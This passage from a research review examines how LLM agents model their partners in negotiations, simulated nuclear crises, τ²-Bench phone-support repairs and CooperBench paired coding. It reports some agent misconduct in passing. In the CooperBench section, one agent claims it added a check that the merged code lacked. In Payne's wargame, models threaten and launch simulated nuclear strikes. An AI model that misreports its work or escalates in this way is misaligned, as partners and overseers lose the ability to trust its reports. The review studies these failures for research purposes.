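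The agents did understand the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, then compared them with the other side's five strongest preferences. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate. Before anyone had made an offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and an annual service plan, which were the seller's top three priorities.

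To find out what went wrong, the researchers checked whether each change an agent made to its offer gave the other side something the agent believed that side wanted, and whether it also advanced the agent's own top priorities. Most concessions brought the agent no gain or came with a loss. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return.

Sellers conceded the most. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

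In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended mostly on the first price either agent mentioned, and little on how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Negotiation researchers call such an opening figure an *anchor*. An agent can be anchored without misjudging its partner, by adjusting the price already proposed instead of working out a better one.

The researchers then required both agents to write down, before each offer, something to give and something to ask for in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides did it, failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer proposed a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the seller's ignored the trade the buyer had just suggested.

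This is the best evidence that an agent can forecast its partner correctly and then use the forecast badly. It is not conclusive, because the lists covered what the other side wanted but not the least it would accept, so an agent could have known its partner's preferences and still misjudged its limits. The standard instructions may also have encouraged agents to give in, since they stressed that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. The sellers asked for too little, though, which does not look like a control error, because a seller that took the buyer's agreement for granted would ask for too much.

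### Late deals and losing deals

Even when agents nearly always agree, the deals can come too late or lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 or about 40 units, but the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal; at a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a profit of 100 agreed in round three counts as 81.

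The researchers compared the models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies in which each side always makes its best response to the other and uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs after every offer and refusal. In this equilibrium, a buyer who goes first gets agreement at once. A seller who goes first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts in round two. The seller therefore expects to be refused half the time, and learns from the refusal which kind of buyer it is facing. Across both cases, agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds.

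In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. After discounting for delay, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. Delay alone cost between 21% and 34% of the possible profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. Since a round between two models takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what a real company would lose.

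Some of the delay came from opening offers that made poor use of the chance that the buyer would refuse. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the quantities that suit the two kinds of buyer. The models' play was partly strategic. High-demand buyers can gain by posing as low-demand ones, and they misrepresented their demand far more often than low-demand buyers, who had no reason to. But high-demand buyers did this least when they were impatient, which is when the equilibrium calls for it most.

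Other delays benefited the side that caused them. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the two took longer to agree than when the roles were reversed, and GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini as the seller. Refusing an offer can be a good move, so we can't tell from the number of rounds alone whether an agent is being stubborn or negotiating well.

The weaker models had a different problem, which was failing to refuse bad deals. Every agent had instructions to reject a deal that would lose it money. Yet in the weakest of the three model tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a deal on which one side could expect a loss, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top one. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. This is a general bargaining failure, since an agent can see that it is losing money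 without predicting its partner's behavior. The weakest tier still reached a deal in 96.8% of negotiations, so a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents bargained well. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the 2025 competition, had the highest rate of losing deals, at 36.2% of its negotiations.

The models also divided the profit more evenly than the equilibrium does. When only the seller was patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. When only the buyer was patient, its equilibrium share was about 91%, but it got 71%. An agent that knows its partner is impatient and doesn't demand more may be wasting useful information, like the car sellers. But the equilibrium offer, like the perfect-reasoning answer in the number-guessing game, is best only against a perfect reasoner, and a model playing against a copy of itself may be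 right to expect the copy to reject a very uneven split.

Buyers got 40% of the profit on average when OpenAI's models negotiated with themselves, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model was also the weakest seller when it faced OpenAI's and Google's best models. The sellers that gave in easily in the Salesforce experiment ran on a Qwen model too, so part of what Cosentino and colleagues found may reflect a tendency of Qwen models. But the sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 also made concessions without getting much in return, which suggests that the tendency is not confined to Qwen.

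### When the other side can go elsewhere

A neighbour who says yes to £300 may still hire the piano to someone who later offers £350. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects automated negotiators. The researchers, who work for a freight technology company, simulated a market in which shippers have goods to move and carriers have trucks. They built nine negotiating programs and put all nine on each side of the market. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, alternating for up to twelve turns.

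A separate procedure then matched shippers with carriers. Each shipper preferred the carrier with the lowest agreed price, and each carrier preferred the shipper with the highest. A carrier could therefore agree on a price with several shippers and still get no work.

One of the programs chooses its offers much as the piano example does, by finding the price x that maximizes

P(accept x) × V(x) + (1 − P(accept x)) × V(continue)

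V(x) is the value of price x to the program, and V(continue) is the expected value of further bargaining. When the program bargains for a carrier, P(accept x) falls smoothly as x rises above the program's estimate of what the shipper will pay. The formula leaves out the chance that the shipper agrees to x and then picks a cheaper carrier.

Another program was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It had practised in isolated negotiations with one opponent at a time, earning a reward whenever the opponent accepted and a larger one for a better price. As a carrier, it got work in 62% of negotiations in a balanced market of nine carriers and nine shippers. When the researchers removed two shippers, its success rate fell to 16%.

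The table compares it with three other carrier programs. Profit here is the price minus a standard rate for the route, averaged over all negotiations. Negotiations in which the carrier got no work count as 0.

| Carrier program | Got work, balanced market | Got work, too few shippers | Profit, balanced market | Profit, too few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in isolated negotiations | 62% | 16% | $90 | $41 |
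| Trained against rivals | 92% | 92% | $29 | $36 |
| Maximizes the formula above | 79% | 76% | $80 | $75 |
| Simple fixed rules | 93% | 94% | −$46 | −$62 |

With seven shippers for nine carriers, the average carrier can get work at most 78% of the time, so the shortage alone explains only a small part of the fall. The policy had also faced rivals in the balanced market, but there even an expensive carrier could be matched with a shipper the others had left over. With too few shippers, the most expensive carriers were left without work.

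The policy had learned how often opponents say yes when they have nobody else to deal with, but it then faced opponents who had other options. It therefore mispredicted them, which comes close to a control error. Agreed deals could not fall through in training, so nothing there taught the policy that a yes might not be final.

The collapse did less damage than one might expect from the 16%. The few jobs the policy won paid about $250 above the standard rate, and its average profit was slightly higher than that of the policy trained against rivals, although the difference is too small to mean much. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced the rival-trained policy's low profits to a mismatch between its training and the conditions in which they used it. The program with simple fixed rules kept getting work without any training, but only by selling below the standard rate. For reasons like this,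 newer tests of negotiators, such as TERMS-Bench, measure more than how often an agent gets a deal.

The researchers also tested nine open language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, in a smaller market. Against the two strongest specialized programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none. As a carrier, Qwen2.5-7B got work every time but bargained poorly, averaging $136 below the standard rate. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got work only 2.5% of the time, because it nearly always exceeded the 90-second reply limit on the researchers' computer, not because of anything the other side did.

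### Rivals who don't back down

In all these experiments, both sides could gain from an agreement. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied openly hostile partners. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models forecast the other's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

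The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and used these values to measure how far off the forecasts were.

| Model | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
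| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

Payne labels forecasts within 50 points "exact", which is generous because the options are unevenly spaced. Limited border incursions are valued at 50 and all-out conventional war at 100, so forecasting one when the rival chose the other still counted as exact. So did forecasting a final nuclear warning when the rival chose all-out nuclear war. For the options from a nuclear test up to a threat against major cities, a forecast counted only if it matched the rival's choice. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast more restraint than its rivals showed, and Gemini tended to forecast less.

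Threats seldom made a rival back down. The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival took a less aggressive action on the next turn in 27% of cases. Nuclear attacks worked even less often. In Payne's detailed count, rivals became less aggressive after 4 of 28 attacks (14%), though the main text gives 18%. The most any model did to back down was return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

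These figures don't show that the models were bad at making or judging threats. To know whether the threats had any effect, we would need to compare the 27% with how often rivals backed down without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so its rivals had good reason to ignore them. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further on a turn, which made refusing to back down a sensible reply to many threats. Many of the patterns are uncertain, as Payne acknowledges, because there were only 21 games.

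The most serious forecasting failures came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its rivals had seen it hold back turn after turn and predicted that it would continue. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on earlier nuclear threats, but that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude still forecast nothing worse than a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

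On what turned out to be the last turn of another game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of smaller nuclear strikes, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. Gemini could not have predicted the accident, but it also failed to predict the strikes GPT-5.2 chose.

Both forecasts were wrong, but whether they were also control errors depends on how the models acted on them. Payne asked for a single predicted move and a rough level of confidence, so a model that saw a one-in-five chance of a nuclear strike could reasonably have predicted a milder move. That would be a control error only if the model then acted as though the strike could not happen. Claude at least mentioned the possibility. Gemini, in the game that ended in nuclear war, decided that its rival was bluffing and wrote, "We double down and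 call that bluff."

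## A support agent that must get the customer to act

Unlike the leaders in Payne's nuclear crises, who wanted each other to fail, a customer who calls a phone company for help has the same goal as the support agent, to get the phone working. The agent still can't fix everything itself. It can turn on roaming for the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or switch off airplane mode.

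*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns this situation into a test for AI agents. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. They call the situation *dual control* because both the agent and the customer must act for the repair to succeed. In an earlier Sierra test, the customer could only talk. The new test is especially useful for studying control errors because the researchers ran the same repairs with and without another person making choices.

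### Who can do what

The test consists of 114 repairs, drawn from 2,285 that a program generated by combining simple faults. The customer complains of no service, poor mobile data, or picture messages that won't send. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, and the customer has 30 for the phone, split evenly between checking its state and changing it. The customer is a *simulated user*, a language model (GPT-4.1 in the original experiments) that follows a written description of the caller and the problem.

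The test's formal model is a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, in which two parties with separate tools and partial views share one outcome. The situation at any moment consists of the company's records, the phone's state, and everything the two parties have said and done. On each turn, one party either uses one of its own tools or sends a message. Only the party that uses a tool sees the result, so the agent learns about the phone only from what the customer reports. At the end, a program checks the phone itself, for example to see whether it has a connection, so an agent gains nothing by wrongly announcing that the phone is fixed.

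In the notation of the concert example, a is the agent's message, b is what the customer then does, and U(a, b) is whether the phone ends up working. The usual way to solve such a model is to compute a strategy for each party in advance, which amounts to a joint plan. The agent can't impose that plan, because the customer follows instructions that the agent never sees.

The agent's rulebook does guard against one form of control error. When the agent asks a customer to pay an overdue bill, the bill's status changes to "Awaiting Payment", and the agent must see it change to "Paid" before telling the customer the payment has gone through. The concert organiser who wrote "hall booked" before the owner replied needed a similar status for unanswered requests.

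### One repair, with and without the customer

In one repair, a customer named John Smith has had no service for several hours. His phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose, but neither he nor the agent knows this at the start.

The agent asks who is calling and looks up the account. It then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the phone shows any signal bars. The customer opens the phone's network status, which also lists the SIM card as invalid, but he answers only the agent's questions, saying that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off and check the signal, but it doesn't come back. The agent asks about the SIM card, learns that it is invalid, and has him take it out and put it back in. The phone then shows a full signal.

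When the agent also controls the phone, it carries out the same four operations in the same order: it reads the network status, turns off airplane mode, checks the SIM card and reseats it. It sends no messages, whereas the agent and the customer exchanged 14. It also sees the invalid SIM card at the first check, without asking.

After its first instruction, the agent in the conversation could have made a control error by recording airplane mode as off without checking. Instead, it asked the customer what the phone showed. *τ²-bench*, Sierra's announcement of the test, stresses this kind of checking. It says that an agent that tells a customer to turn on data roaming must also make sure that the customer can find the setting and has changed it.

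### Three conditions

Barres and colleagues compared three versions of the test:

| | Agent controls everything | Customer controls the phone | Agent also has the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the phone's settings | Agent | Customer | Customer |
| Who sees the phone's readings | Agent | Customer | Customer |
| How the agent learns of the complaint | Written ticket | Conversation | Conversation |
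| Whether the agent knows the required actions | No | No | Yes |

When the agent controls everything, the joint calculation is correct because the agent chooses both a and b. In the other two versions, the customer chooses b.

The researchers ran each repair four times. When the customer controlled the phone, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 succeeded in 34% of attempts and its o4-mini in 42%. When the agent controlled everything, those rates rose to about 52% and 67%. Both models also did better when they were given the solution, and o4-mini improved more.

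These models date from April 2025, and their scores are now of historical interest. Working alone, gpt-4.1 failed about 48% of the time, and with a customer it failed 66% of the time, so most of its failures probably had nothing to do with sharing control.

A more detailed troubleshooting guide helped both models slightly, except when they already had the solution. In that case it lowered their scores, and Barres and colleagues suggest that having two sets of instructions may have confused them.

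### Longer repairs and more anxious customers

Repairs take from one to twelve actions. When the customer controlled the phone, both models' success rates fell almost to zero on repairs that needed more than seven. Both models did better when they controlled everything, by 30 or 40 points on short repairs but by less than 20 on long ones.

A smaller gap in success rates on long repairs doesn't necessarily mean that the customer matters less in them. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.8 when working alone and 0.6 when working through a customer. On a two-step repair, it succeeds 64% of the time alone and 36% with the customer, a gap of 28 points. On an eight-step repair, it succeeds 17% of the time alone and 2% with the customer, a gap of 15 points. The customer makes every step riskier in both cases, but the gap is smaller on the long repair because the agent rarely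 finishes it even when working alone.

The researchers also varied the description of the customer. One was a patient 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone settings. Another was a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with questions, and worries that restarting the phone will delete precious photos. A third group of repairs had no customer description. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but with no description they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

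The comparison is rough because each repair was randomly assigned only one customer description. The three kinds of customer therefore had different repairs, and some of the difference may come from the faults. Barres and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the difference between an expert and a novice. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) tried to address this by telling agents in telephone support and retail what kind of customer they had. According to the language models that graded the conversations, agents often asked for clarification they didn't need, but also often failed to ask for confirmation when they should have.

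### What the drop consists of

Handing the phone to the customer changes several things at once, so a mistaken belief about what the customer will do is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

One is hidden information. The agent can no longer read the phone, and it may never ask for the fact it needs. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) shows how much this can matter on a different test, in which a simulated user knows things the agent needs. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of tasks when it received all that information at the start, far more than when it had to ask. It completed 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything.

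Communication is another. An agent can know exactly what the customer should do and describe it badly, or lose track of the conversation.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Reviewers read 50 of the telephone conversations and found customer errors in eight, or 16%. In three of the eight, the error made the repair impossible. Such errors can't happen when there is no customer, so they could account for up to 6 of the 18 points that gpt-4.1 lost, although three conversations are too few for a reliable estimate. The simulated customers in the retail and airline tests made errors in 40% and 47% of conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in the telephone test to the phone's tools, which limit what the customer can do and give it real readings to report.

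The rest may include control errors, such as assuming that the customer has already followed an instruction. The 18 and 25 points are therefore a rough upper limit on how many points these two models lose to control errors. This limit assumes that the customer never helps, for example by noticing something the agent missed. A further test condition, in which the agent could read the phone directly but still had to ask the customer to change anything, would have narrowed the range.

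The version that gives the agent the solution doesn't separate these causes either. Barres and colleagues describe it as removing the need for the agent to reason, but a list of the required actions also reveals which faults the phone has, so the agent no longer needs to find that out from the customer.

The test is also unlikely to reveal mistaken assumptions about compliance, because the customer nearly always complies. The customer is instructed to use a tool only when the agent asks, to report the results truthfully, and to follow the agent's guidance with "mild frustration" if the first attempt fails. When a repair might cost money, the description often specifies in advance what the customer will accept. For example, one customer is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but not to change plans. An agent that assumed the customer would obey would usually be right, as the planners in the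 cooking game were when they played with copies of themselves.

The customer does resist if the agent sends several instructions together, as a planner with a complete joint plan might. The customer replies that it can do only one at a time. This sets the agent back only slightly, since it can start again with the first instruction.

Later researchers have sometimes made the simulated customer even more obliging. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, studied failed conversations and then rewrote the customer's instructions, telling it to be helpful and cooperative and to carry out requests "immediately and accurately". Real customers are less reliable, and *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reports that agents score much lower when simulated customers are uncooperative.

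### The same test in late 2026

The best models now complete nearly all the repairs. In November 2026, two models scored 99.1% and a third scored 98.8% on Artificial Analysis' public ranking, the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the telephone repairs were still unchanged in May, although Sierra had corrected more than 75 tasks in the airline and retail tests. The improvement since 2025 therefore probably did not come from easier repairs.

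Nobody seems to have published a new comparison of full and shared control. The ICML conference version of *τ²-Bench* still reports success rates of 34% to 49% and a drop of about 20%. But newer scores limit how large the gap can be for the strongest models. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, October 2026) reports results on three new samples of 114 repairs each, made up mostly or entirely of difficult picture-message repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 110 or 111 repairs in each sample with the customer controlling the phone, so controlling the phone itself could add at most four repairs per sample, or 3.5 percentage points.

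Smaller models still fail often, and their failures are easier to diagnose than those of 2025. Vatsa and Eiers gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, different kinds of help with one sample of 114 picture-message repairs:

| What handled the repairs | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no help | 31 |
| Qwen, reasoning before each reply | 62 |
| Qwen with an ordered checklist | 69 |
| Qwen with the checklist and exact wording for each message | 99 |
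| Qwen with a list of the required actions | 106 |
| A fixed program with no language model | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no help | 111 |

The same model played the customer in every row, and it still had to carry out every step on the phone. When Qwen was given a checklist of the required actions, it got the customer to complete them in 93% of repairs. Its main difficulty was therefore working out what to ask for, rather than getting the customer to do it. Wording also mattered, since giving Qwen the exact messages led to 30 more repairs than the checklist alone.

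Across the three samples, 198 of Qwen's 226 failures ended with the agent passing the customer to a human while it still had checks to try. In one of them, the customer was abroad with roaming turned off. Qwen found that airplane mode was on and corrected another network setting, but never asked whether the customer was travelling, though the customer would have answered. It then said it had run out of standard steps and handed the customer over. An agent that overestimated the customer's obedience would be more likely to keep troubleshooting than to give up early.

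The choice of simulated customer also made a large difference. When Qwen reasoned before each reply, it completed 62 of the 114 repairs with another copy of Qwen as the customer and 103 with Claude Opus 5.5. This difference of 36 percentage points is larger than either drop that Barres and colleagues measured when they gave the customer control of the phone. A new comparison of full and shared control would therefore need more than one kind of simulated customer.

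The fixed program's success is the most awkward result for using this test to study how agents predict people. Sierra said in its announcement that agents would have to model the customer explicitly and reason about what the customer was likely to do. Vatsa and Eiers' program does very little of this, yet it completed 79% of the repairs. It works through the checks in a set order, sends a prepared instruction for each one, and uses simple rules to read the reply. If it can't interpret a reply, it asks the customer to describe what the phone shows.

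The order of the checks hardly mattered. In a version where Qwen wrote the messages that the program couldn't, the calculated order led to 102 completed repairs, the troubleshooting guide's order to 103, and a random order to 97. The program did well because it asked for every relevant check and waited for each answer. It had no plan for a customer who wouldn't restart the phone for fear of losing photos, but it rarely needed one because these customers were so cooperative.

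## Programming agents that misjudge their teammates

Programming, like the telephone repairs, lets researchers compare full and shared control, because one AI agent can do a job alone or two can split it. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents succeeded much less often than one.

Their test has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that both features can work together. But the features overlap, and when the researchers wrote a separate solution for each one, the two solutions clashed in 77% of tasks.

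Each agent works in its own copy of the program and sees only its own feature's description. It can't see its partner's copy, but it can send messages at any time, which the partner receives before its next action. When both agents have finished, the test merges the two copies and runs the checks for both features. The pair succeeds only if every check passes. In the solo version, one agent receives both descriptions and writes both features.

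### One agent or two

| Model | Solo successes | Successes as a pair | Share of solo success lost | Share lost, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% | 32% |
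| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 46% | 41% |

Khatua and colleagues say that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half as often as alone. The counts are slightly better than that. The paper's abstract says success was 30% lower on average, but both averages in the table show a larger drop. Even in the last column, which gives each band of difficulty about equal weight so that a large number of easy or hard tasks can't dominate the result, success fell 41% for the models together. The abstract of the version presented at a conference in October 2026 says "at least 30%", which fits better, since every model's success fell at least 32% on the adjusted measure.

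The solo agent has an advantage because it reads both descriptions. In the October version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three out of ten, so splitting the work doesn't make the tasks impossible. They also report that pairs of agents using the best models still failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could write its own feature when working alone.

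On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added the same independent risk of failure, as each approval did in the concert example, success would have fallen only to 57% and then 47%. The steeper fall makes sense if problems arise between pairs of agents, because three agents form three pairs and four form six. But Khatua and colleagues don't report a single-agent score for these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from poor coordination rather than from having more code to combine.

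### Why messages did not help

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. To test the effect, the researchers reran every task without the message tool. Messages made the two agents less likely to edit the same lines but hardly changed how many tasks succeeded.

Part of the explanation is how the test merges the code. It first tries an ordinary merge, which fails if both agents have changed the same block of lines. It then tries keeping both versions, and finally passes any remaining conflicts to a small language model trained to resolve them.

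| Model | Messages | Success with an ordinary merge | Success after automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 20.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 16.7% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, messages increased GPT-5's successes by almost half. The automatic repair then fixed most of the same clashes for agents that hadn't exchanged messages, and the advantage disappeared. Messages would help more in a project without that repair step.

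The repair can't help when two pieces of code can be merged as text but do incompatible things. In one task, two agents each had to add a setting to the same function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent's setting controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other's controlled the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a clash, the second agent included both settings in its copy, and it reported that the first agent's setting defaulted to True when it should have been False. The first agent had mentioned the correct value but didn't notice the error, and the task failed.

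Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but bad at agreeing on what the code should do. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included instructions that agents "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should coordinate "line-by-line", but no instruction to agree on how the two features should behave together.

Some kinds of message did go with fewer clashes. When an agent's first message contained a plan, edits clashed in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided clashes also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they shared. Questions probably don't cause clashes, though. Agents may ask more of them after they run into problems.

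### What went wrong in fifty failed runs

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations of the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to failed communication. With only 50 runs, the ranking of these causes is uncertain, because the true share of expectation failures could be from about 29% to 56%.

The communication failures are the easiest to recognize. In one, an agent found a conflict and asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" The partner never answered, and both kept working from assumptions that might not match.

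In a commitment failure, an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent said it would add a check at the start of a function, at lines 100 to 104, and later reported that the check was in place. The merged program had no such check, and the agent's partner had relied on the claim.

In an expectation failure, an agent has been told what its partner is doing but works as if it didn't know. One agent announced that it would edit prompts.py and call a function its partner was writing. The partner said exactly where its code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though the partner's code would never exist, and the merge failed.

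In most of these "expectation failure" runs, the agent took no account of a partner that had clearly stated its plan. Despite the name, this is closer to forgetting that there is a partner than to a control error, in which an agent counts on its partner too much.

Control errors are more likely among the broken commitments, where the agent that believed the promise would be the one making the error. In one task, an agent was to use camera data to turn photographs the right way up, and its partner was then to crop them. The partner's message listed the turning step as part of the finished sequence, and both agents said they expected no conflicts. The code merged cleanly, but the turning step was missing, so the program cropped photographs that were still on their side. The partner had recorded someone else's promise as a fact, as the concert organiser did with the "hall booked" entry.

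The 32% describes agents that broke promises, so it is still not a count of control errors. The researchers did not measure how certain the agents' partners were that the promises would be kept. Relying on a promise can also be the best choice available, since an agent that also writes its partner's part as a precaution may cause the clash it was trying to avoid. Missing code doesn't always mean a broken promise, because in another failed run one agent rewrote a section and the merge silently dropped what its partner had added there.

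### Too little trust, or too much

Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that the way developers train models may contribute to the expectation failures. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, since a user may be trying to mislead them. In this test, an agent can't check anything its partner says about the other copy. If it therefore gives those messages little weight, it will carry on as though its partner's work did not exist. The researchers call this the "trust paradox."

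The hypothesis can't explain the agents that trusted too much. More trust would help an agent that ignores its partner's plans, but it would harm one that relies on a step its partner never wrote. Both agents need to estimate reasonably well how likely their partner is to do what it said, and they need a way to check whether it did.

Another, simpler explanation is that an agent working on its own code loses track of messages it read many steps earlier. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving agents the same information from either the partner or the test software. If distrust is the problem, agents should use the information better when it comes from the software.

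### When agents can see each other's code

The CooperBench project has since tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on about 50 tasks. In this May 2026 comparison, a single agent succeeded on 51% of tasks, while pairs that could only exchange messages succeeded on 27% (CooperBench, 2026). Pairs that also shared their code through Git, the standard tool for tracking and merging changes, had less need to trust each other and succeeded on 56%.

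That last figure probably owed a little to luck. On the full set of tasks, CooperBench reports 51% for pairs sharing code and 56% for a single agent, so sharing code removed most of the gap. We would expect this if distrust had been the obstacle, but it is weak evidence because an agent that can fetch its partner's code can also combine the two features itself before the final merge.

Teams with a leader scored 61%, better than a single agent. The leader writes one feature, then takes the other agent's code, fits the two together and tests the result, so it no longer has to predict what its partner will produce. The median leader worked for more than two minutes after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had worked in total. Shared notes and a shared task list also seem to matter. In a smaller test, the team succeeded in 31 of 50 tasks with both, 20 of 48 without the task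 list and 15 of 46 without the notes. A formal system of requests and replies made no difference on the full set.

All these scores are probably too low, because some of the tasks are faulty. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 183 tasks whose hidden checks require something that the description omits or leaves unclear. In nine of them, a setting is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the checks. Without the faulty tasks, GPT-5.5's scores rise to 66% alone, 59% for pairs sharing code and 74% for teams with a leader. The single agent passed 51 of the faulty tasks and the pairs passed 52, so including these tasks made the gap between them look smaller. Du and colleagues compiled the list while testing their own system, which had passed only 21 of the removed tasks, so an independent check would be useful.

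They also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to compare one agent with two. A single agent succeeded on 26 of 47 tasks and an ordinary pair on 13, the same halving as in January. A pair using their system, Relic, succeeded on 28. In Relic, agents propose working rules when something goes wrong, and the software that runs the agents enforces any rule the team adopts. In this test, both agents also had to confirm the same merged code before submitting it, which may account for much of the improvement.

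### Promises that software can check

Some of the original pairs coordinated well without any special system, though Khatua and colleagues say this was rare. Some of these pairs agreed on the exact lines each agent would edit, which prevents clashes if both keep to them. Others divided the work and had each agent confirm the division, so both knew the message had arrived. In a few runs, one agent described two complete plans and let its partner choose.

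The researchers recommend that agents make promises their partners can check. An agent could paste the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, so that its partner can copy it exactly. In the Jinja task, one such message would have settled the default value. Asking agents to coordinate better is unlikely to be enough, because the prompt already required exact line ranges and a final report, and rewording it brought only small gains.

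A promise can also take the form of a small test. In a June 2026 experiment from CooperBench's *CooperAgents*, one GPT-5.5 agent finished its feature and left behind a runnable check. The second agent started from the first one's code and had to keep that check passing while it added its own feature. On 14 tasks where the second agent had often broken the first one's work, this raised successes from five to eight. On two other sets, where that problem was rare or absent, it lowered successes by one. These are small numbers from single runs, and the project had designed the check after studying failures in the first set.

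The agents in that experiment took turns. When agents worked at the same time on the same 14 tasks, they succeeded on only two, or three with checks. An agent that starts from finished code doesn't have to predict its partner's work, but the pair loses the time it would have saved by working in parallel.

Another remedy is to decide in advance which agent may edit which files. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that gives each agent separate files and fixes the order in which their work is merged. Such a joint plan can be legitimate because the planner assigns both agents' work, but it still depends on the agents keeping to their assignments. None of the five agents Muku checked strayed, which is encouraging, but that result would not be very surprising even if one agent in four strayed.

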